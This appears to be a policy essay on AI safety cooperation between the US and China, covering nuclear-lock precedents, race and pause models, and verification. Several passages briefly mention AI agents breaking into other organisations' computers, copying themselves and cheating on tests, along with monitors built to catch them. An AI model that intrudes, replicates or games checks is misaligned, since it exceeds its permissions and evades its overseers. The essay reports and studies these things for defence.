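In the earlier example of two developers racing to finish first, the home developer finished first 60% of the time with a 10% risk of catastrophe, the rival's risk was 20%, and the total risk was 14%. Suppose the home country gives its rival a safety method that cuts the rival's risk to 12%. The total falls to

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 12% = 10.8%.

The method might also make the rival's AI more capable. If it made both sides equally likely to finish first, the total risk would be 11%, still below 14%. Someone who cares only about avoiding a catastrophe should still share the method.

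Someone who cares which country wins may disagree. The American official in that example valued a safe American success at 1, a safe Chinese success at 0.5 and a catastrophe at 0, while a Brazilian valued a safe Chinese success at 0.95.

| Situation | Total risk | Expected value to the American official | Expected value to the Brazilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared | 14% | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Method shared, no help with capability | 10.8% | 0.72 | 0.87 |
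| Method shared, race becomes even | 11% | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The official gains from sharing the method only if the home developer's chance of finishing first stays above about 56.5%, a drop of at most 3.5 percentage points. The Brazilian would want the United States to share even if that made the developers equally likely to finish first. Rivalry thus makes a host share too little safety technology for the same reason it makes the host develop AI too fast.

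### Locks for nuclear weapons

The best-known precedent is the permissive action link, or PAL, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. American engineers developed it around 1960, when the United States kept many nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe and worried about who might get hold of them. President Kennedy ordered locks for those weapons in 1962. The first versions were fairly simple and stopped a weapon from being armed without the right code. Engineers built later versions deep into the warhead so a thief couldn't easily bypass them.

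A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) notes that American officials could explain the early locks without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

The United States did not always help rivals with safety technology. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared four cases using archives and 20 interviews.

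| Country | Years | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic locks | Described them |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex locks | Withheld them |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex locks | Withheld them |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex safety and security technology | Shared it |

The United States had a reason to want safe weapons in all four countries, so self-interest alone doesn't explain the pattern. Ding argues that complex safety technology depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a job and can't fully write down. An engineer can describe a basic lock in a conversation, but fitting a complex lock to a foreign warhead requires engineers from both countries to solve problems together. Each side may learn something about the other's designs in the process, so each has to trust that the other is asking only for what the job requires.

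American and Russian weapons scientists had a chance to build trust by working together. In 1988, before the Soviet Union collapsed, they collaborated on measuring nuclear explosions. From 1994 they cooperated on storing and monitoring nuclear material, under security rules that both governments had agreed on beforehand. They mostly exchanged procedures and general techniques rather than weapon designs.

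Chinese and American weapons laboratories also held exchanges in the 1990s, but the relationship was newer and more one-sided. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the United States led in nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety, while China was a latecomer eager to learn. Critics can easily portray an exchange as a gift to a rival when knowledge flows mostly one way.

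The four cases fit Ding's theory, but the countries also differed in other ways. Russia already had thousands of advanced warheads, so American know-how could add little to its strength, and its economic collapse made the theft of nuclear material an urgent danger. China was still modernising a much smaller arsenal. Pakistan was outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help other countries make nuclear weapons, so American lawyers had reason to object even to sharing a lock. There were only three attempts to share complex technology, and only one succeeded, so these differences may have mattered more than trust.

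RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the history of permissive action links (PALs) to AI. It suggests that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest, and that contact between experts now could make cooperation possible later. But it warns that help with safety could advance Chinese capabilities, and considers risk management protocols and incident reporting less risky than technical work. These recommendations conflict if engineers learn to trust each other by solving technical problems together, because talks that avoid those problems will build less trust.

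### A safer rival may take more risks

Risk compensation means taking more risks because a safety measure has made them less dangerous. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, and that this cancelled out the lives saved. Later studies of seat-belt laws mostly found a smaller effect or none. A government with better locks on its nuclear weapons might similarly station more of them near a border.

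The speed model shows when this could make safety technology backfire. Suppose a rival country has the same shares of gains and harm as the host in earlier examples. It receives technology that halves expected harm at every speed, then chooses a new speed.

| Case | Rival's speed before and after | Expected world harm before | Harm after, if speed stayed the same | Harm after, at the new speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
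| Lesser catastrophe | 0.83 → 0.91 | 69 | 35 | 41 |
| Extinction, with a strategic prize of 1,000 | 0.72 → 0.84 | 5,244 | 2,622 | 3,528 |
| Extinction, no strategic prize | 0.11 → 0.20 | 123 | 62 | 200 |

The rival's extra speed cancels about a fifth of the benefit in the first case and about a third in the second, much as faster racing offset part of the gain from audits in Gan's model. In the last case, the technology makes the world worse off. The rival had been very cautious because AI was so dangerous, and now it nearly doubles its speed.

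If A is what the rival stands to gain (bG + S in the earlier notation), expected world harm at its chosen speed is

H × (A/(A + dH))².

This is largest when dH equals A, which is when the rival chooses a speed of 0.5. A small improvement in safety therefore reduces expected harm if the rival is going faster than 0.5, and increases it if the rival is going slower. In this model, sharing works best with a rival that is already going fast. Help for a cautious rival would need to come with a speed limit, and the two countries would have to verify compliance.

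In the model, the rival knows exactly how much safer its AI has become and adjusts its speed freely. But a method that prevents accidents nobody had expected wouldn't change the rival's speed, because the rival wasn't holding back for fear of them. For example, if a company didn't know its agents were breaking into other organisations' computers, a new monitor that stopped them wouldn't lead it to speed up.

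### Secrets, backdoors and domestic politics

Sharing can reveal a country's weaknesses or details of its best technology. In 2007, the New York Times reported that some American officials had feared Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from PALs, and that the same fear had kept the Clinton administration from sharing them with China. In AI, Bucknall and colleagues give the example of research into how AI-assisted hackers might attack a country's digital infrastructure. Researchers would need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, and a rival who joined the project would learn where it was vulnerable.

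In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue for safety talks because they give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. But if Chinese officials think this is the purpose of the talks, they will send people who reveal as little as possible.

Governments can agree in advance on what each side may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a set resolution. The observed country can inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that AI verification could work the same way, confirming only the kinds of facts both sides have agreed to reveal.

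The country receiving safety technology can also distrust it. According to the New York Times report, Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch that would let the United States disable their weapons. A Chinese laboratory would similarly worry that American software for monitoring AI agents might send data abroad or shut down on command. It could also worry that a shared test contained malicious code.

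Open development reduces this problem. Bucknall and colleagues propose publishing the code of jointly developed verification tools and paying outsiders to find flaws, mainly so that neither side could secretly fake compliance. The US government chose an encryption standard in a similar way. In 1997, it invited cryptographers around the world to submit designs and attack one another's. Two Belgians designed the winner, which banks and governments in many countries now use. Users didn't have to trust American officials, because rival cryptographers had already searched the design for weaknesses.

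Politicians may also lose support at home by sharing safety technology with a rival, because they can expect immediate criticism and voters will never see the accidents it prevents. In 1999, a US House committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American nuclear weapon designs, and exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended that year. Today's AI talks carry a similar political risk. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe mistrust between the two countries and accusations of AI theft.

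Existing cooperation can also break down. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026, as part of a series of unofficial talks that began in 2018. Such meetings can maintain relationships, but the participants can't commit their governments.

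### Which AI safety work is easiest to share

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of technical cooperation by the risks they would create for a country working with a rival.

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival catch up or pull ahead | Exposes sensitive information | Gives chances for sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
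| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They conclude that verification and protocols are the most suitable areas, though they don't rule out the other two. The ratings are judgements and cover only the risks of cooperating, not how much each kind of cooperation would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Protocols are rated best because they contain what both sides already know. For the same reason, they may do little for a rival that lacks the skill to follow them.

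Some evaluations are riskier to share with rivals than others. A test of how often a model gives false or biased answers reveals nothing about national defence, and one laboratory can send it to another as a file. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains specialist knowledge that could itself be dangerous, and a developer could use the score as a guide to building such a model. Evaluators also look for ways to draw out a model's full abilities, such as telling it to "think step by step". That instruction improved performance on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their products. Sharing a better technique would help a rival immediately.

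Tests of monitoring systems look safer to share than tests of the models themselves. A laboratory could publish recorded agent runs, some of which include a break-in, so that others can check whether their monitors detect it. Bucknall and colleagues think this kind of sharing would avoid the main risk of improving a rival's capabilities. It would also help developers notice sooner when agents break in, as OpenAI's did.

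Alignment training, which aims to make a model follow human intentions, is the hardest to separate from capability. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes the model less likely to produce harmful answers, but also much more useful to customers. The general method is public and easy to explain, but making it work on a new frontier model takes experience with data, failed training runs and small adjustments. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and the people who have it also know how to make models more capable.

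Interpretability is the study of how a model works internally. Researchers can publish their methods, and each country can apply them to its own models without showing anyone the results. Sharing risks exposing confidential information mainly if one side wants to inspect the other's unreleased models. American and Chinese researchers can avoid this by studying open-weight models together, since these are already available to everyone. Interpretability methods might also help developers improve their models, but less directly than a better training method would.

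Better security at Chinese laboratories would benefit Americans by making it harder for terrorists and criminals to steal models, but it would also make it harder for American intelligence agencies to see what those laboratories were doing. Bucknall and colleagues suggest cooperating on general standards for protecting model weights while each developer keeps its own defences secret. Countries already share encryption standards this way. However, such standards don't protect a model whose developer publishes the weights, as many Chinese developers do.

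The table below extends the ratings to these kinds of work. The entries for alignment training and interpretability are inferences from how that work is done.

| Safety work | How easily it passes to a rival | How much it also raises capability | How much it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and rules for reporting incidents | Easily, as text | Hardly at all | Little |
| Tests of ordinary behaviour and of monitors | Easily, as files and software | Little | Little |
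| Tests of weapons and hacking skills | With difficulty, through specialists | Somewhat | A lot |
| Interpretability | Methods easily, skill less so | Somewhat | Little, unless one side inspects the other's models |
| Alignment training | General method easily, skill with difficulty | A lot | Training data and methods |
| Security standards | Easily | Hardly at all | Little, if actual defences stay secret |

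By Ding's reasoning, governments could start sharing the simpler safety technologies now, as the United States did with basic locks. Alignment training may do the most to prevent a loss of control, but it is closer to the complex locks that the United States withheld from China. Sharing it would require years of contact between engineers, which may be too slow given how quickly AI is advancing.

### What countries shared in 2025 and 2026

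Most sharing happens through open publication, which requires no agreement between governments. Researchers in both the United States and China can read Anthropic's account of its models' break-ins and Shanghai AI Laboratory's report on agents that copy themselves. Some researchers in the two countries also work together directly. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and kept that position, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Publication also helps countries outside any bargain between the two rivals. Its main limitation is that companies choose what to publish, and readers can't learn all the skill behind a paper from the paper alone.

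Government institutes have cooperated more closely, but mainly with allies. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. That year, an international network of institutes also ran a trial using evaluation software from Britain and Singapore. Both packages are public, so a Chinese laboratory can use them without joining the network. China did contribute to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, along with about 30 other countries, the EU and the UN. A Chinese government think tank also published safety commitments that several leading Chinese developers signed, much as Western companies had done at a summit in Seoul.

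Direct exchange between the American and Chinese governments was much more limited. They held one meeting dedicated to AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the Trump administration agreed to a new round of safety talks.

During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

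An incident channel is a good first step by the measures above, since it is simple, reveals little and doesn't improve either side's capabilities. But it needs a shared definition of an incident. Bucknall and colleagues point out that any standard has to specify how serious an incident must be before a country reports it, what the report should contain and who receives it. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government might also hesitate to report an accident that made its laboratories look careless. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis comes.

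The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent expected the two countries to share testing methods as well as incident reports at the November dialogue in Shenzhen. RAND had advised against starting with technical matters. The risk of sharing testing methods depends on the tests. The countries could exchange ways to check whether agents cheat without revealing much, but exchanging the classified American test of hacking ability would reveal a lot.

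After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This extends the 2024 agreement beyond nuclear weapons. Each side can adopt the idea by itself, as with the basic locks of the 1960s, but neither can easily see whether the other has.

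The United States and China kept competing during the talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that new American restrictions on AI chips were testing the improved relationship. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. Both positions are compatible with a narrow exchange of warnings and tests, which would not limit either country's development.

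A channel between two rivals also leaves out other countries. If an American agent broke into a Chinese government website, Beijing might now hear about it quickly. Australia would gain nothing from the channel unless Washington or Beijing chose to pass on a warning.

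## Sharing gains and verifying restraint

Exchanging warnings and tests can make AI development safer, but it leaves both countries with the same reasons to hurry. A host country would have less reason to hurry if it shared its gains with others. Rivals could also slow down together and verify each other's restraint, so that neither fell behind by being careful.

### What a host country could share

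*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, GovAI, 2025) describes three motives for sharing. Some people want poorer countries to grow faster, and others want those countries to be able to build and regulate AI for themselves. The third motive is the only selfish one for host countries, which may want allies, customers or foreign support for safety rules.

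The paper covers sharing money, access to models, and the resources for building them, such as computing power. It also recommends giving poorer countries a voice in AI governance. The last two columns below are inferences from how each form of sharing works.

| Shared | Examples | Can the host take it back? | Effect on the recipient's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Cash transfers, company shares, a global fund | Not once it has paid | Small, unless the recipient buys chips |
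| Access to models | Cheaper subscriptions, open-weight models | Yes, unless it has published the weights | Moderate |
| Computing power | Cloud credits, a shared pool, chips | Credits yes, chips abroad hardly | Large |
| A say in decisions | Votes or vetoes on development | Only by breaking the agreement | Influence over the pace |

Existing schemes for sharing the gains from AI are small. The US export bank approved less than $8 million for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. In early 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $240 a year everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income per person in low-income countries.

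A host could also offer benefits in exchange for caution. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an international agency that would spread access to AI and monitor safety. Only countries that complied with its safeguards could import the most advanced chips. The nuclear precedent is mixed, because civilian technology can help a country build weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

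### How sharing changes the speed a country wants

In the speed model, a host country that received half of the gains and bore a tenth of the harm preferred a speed of 0.83, while the best speed for the world was 0.50. The table shows what happens if the host gives some of its gains to other countries.

| Part of its gains the host gives away | Host's preferred speed | Preferred speed of all other countries together |
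|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Modest sharing barely slows the host. A fixed yearly payment wouldn't slow it at all, because the host would owe the same amount at any speed. Sharing economic gains also does not reduce the strategic prize. With a strategic prize of 100, a host that gave away 80% of its economic gains would still choose a speed of 0.92.

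Sharing gains also makes the recipients less cautious. If a country that suffers 10% of the harm receives 10% of the gains instead of 2%, its preferred speed rises from 0.17 to 0.50. At 20% it prefers 0.67, which is too fast for the world. A government that depends on AI income might also hesitate to support a pause. Sharing therefore brings countries' preferred speeds closer together, but too large a share could lead a cautious country to favor moving too fast as well.

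### Promises that a winner might break

Sharing gains can also make losing a race less frightening. Tan found that giving the loser part of the prize could delay deployment, but a rival has to believe the winner will pay. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, sharing half of the prize doubled the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.6. If the follower thinks there is a 20% chance of payment, safety rises to just 0.33.

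A country that gained a decisive advantage could break its promise without anyone being able to punish it. Even a weaker host could cut off access to its models, as Washington did for 19 days in June 2026. Dennis and colleagues warn that recipients who had planned around the benefits could end up more vulnerable than before.

A host can make its promise more credible by handing over something it can't easily take back, such as chips. But sharing technology can narrow the gap between rivals and encourage a country to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. In the example, suppose sharing cuts the lead from 0.3 to 0.2. Safety is then 0.4 if the follower fully believes the promise, but 0.22 if it sees only a 20% chance that the promise will be kept, which is worse than sharing nothing. Money paid in advance avoids much of this problem, though a rival that fears military defeat may not accept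 money as compensation.

### How long rivals can pause together

A mutual pause lasts only if each country can detect cheating in time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas and methods from the leader. At first, diffusion provides 81% of its progress. When the leader pauses, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy and must rely on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

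A simplified version shows why. If u is the initial ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research, and diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap each month, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + u)/δ.

With u = 3.9 and δ = 13.2%, this is about 12 months. Gan assumed the 12 months, taking that figure and the six-month lag from Lifland and colleagues. The follower's reliance on diffusion would have to be 81% for both figures to hold.

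If both countries pause and keep doing safety research, the gap stays the same and the pause can last longer than 12 months. In the model, the probability of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 80% if both race, 27% after a 12-month mutual pause and 2.3% after a 36-month one. But each country would still do best by advancing in secret while the other paused:

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
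|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

If monitoring detects a secret advance in time, the other country restarts and the cheater gets only 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches 32%, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. About two thirds of attempts would still succeed at that level, so a government that wanted near-certain detection would need far more monitoring.

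Monitoring also has to cost each country less than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. At Gan's assumed price, spending 1.5 gives a 32% chance of detection in 6.9 months. The agreement therefore holds as long as a secret advance would take at least 6.9 months to catch up with the leader.

That time shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so a country that starts cheating later can do its research faster. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. It passes 6.9 months at month 18.9, when the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive. Other assumptions change the date:

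| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The other country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

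Matched safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, so there is less reason to cheat and more reason to spend on monitoring. The model's range ends at 31.8. Beyond that point, the planned 36-month pause would end before a secret advance could succeed.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan chose the payoffs, including the high value of strategic control, as illustrations, and the dates are sensitive to them. The payoffs assume a 40% risk of catastrophe from a race and a 10% risk from a mutual pause. If the risks were instead 80% and 2.3%, as in the simulations, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart a race that would probably kill everyone. Its threat to respond would not be credible until safety research had made a race less deadly, and the agreement would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

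The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a serious strategic loss. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still finishes first after restarting on schedule. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

Another assumption is that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The evidence on American and Chinese developers doesn't establish a gap of that size. The assumed gap matters most if the slower country's AI remains dangerous after the faster country finishes. In that case, the risk after a 12-month pause by the leader alone is 94%, compared with 62% if both countries learn equally fast. The main results rest on the very favourable assumption that the first country to finish somehow removes the danger from the other.

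The model includes the resources that inspections use but not the secrets they might reveal, and the Chinese government may object more to exposing its laboratories than to paying for inspectors.

### Domestic rules while a rival races

Without an agreement, a leader that restrains its own companies can make the world less safe, as the earlier example of a monthly risk ceiling showed. The results depend on how the leader slows down:

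| Leader's policy while the follower races | Probability of a catastrophe in either country |
|---|---|
| No restraint | 80% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% |
| Companies must use older models for their research | 87% |
| 12-month pause, with all compute serving customers | 71% |
| 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% |

Without a follower, the ceiling would cut the leader's own risk from 75% to 65%, and the older-models rule would cut it to 68%. With a follower, both rules backfire because they slow the leader late in the race.

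According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a podcast interview, Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it, partly because slower American progress would slow China too. Gan's model includes that effect, yet two of the rules still backfire. The United States would therefore need to choose a rule that is safe even if China declines.

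### Plan A's five-year pause

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a much longer agreement, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040.

In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains how the two countries would check on each other. They would trace existing chips through sales records, control the supply of new ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides could inspect. The authors estimate that this would cover 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about such covert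 projects.

Plan A's initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. That is little compared with the stakes. In Gan's example, by contrast, monitoring uses up more than half of the gain from cooperation even at the start. Plan A's monitoring might therefore be much cheaper than Gan assumes, at least in money.

Cheap monitoring might not be enough to sustain a five-year pause. Gan's equations imply that a country advancing secretly at month 60 would catch the leader in about five weeks. To sustain the pause, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of Gan's figure, and the other country would have to respond almost instantly. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, catching up would take nearly five months. The growth rate of computing power may therefore matter as much as the quality of inspections.

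Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes a similar objection. Plan A would pause software progress from about 2030, while total compute grew about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, AI could improve far faster than it would have without the deal.

Plan A would make the build-up reversible. Each country would hold kill switches for its rival's new computing power and could destroy it if the agreement failed, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Gan's model doesn't include this response, so it may understate how long Plan A could last. But kill switches could also tempt a government to strike first in a crisis. A critic argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan explains mutual destruction of compute in detail but has no procedures for making decisions.

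Plan A also lets other companies and countries catch up with the leader, to prevent one project from dominating. In Gan's model, this makes a pause harder to maintain, because equal rivals have no lead to protect them while they respond. They could never sustain an agreement if a six-month lead were decisive, but could sustain one for 12.4 months if it took a 12-month lead.

Limiting compute would address the problem more directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous research and the scale of training, while people kept access to safe existing applications. Limits on training alone wouldn't stop Gan's clock if countries kept buying chips for other uses. Countries would also need to limit the supply of chips or be able to disable them.

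Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. As a smaller step, IFP recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures before either country commits to a pause.

Plan A combines mutual restraint with benefit sharing. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI and part of the wealth it created. But they would have little say, and Alexander says including them would be a "nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary. Their share would therefore depend on a promise from two governments that could carry out the plan without them.
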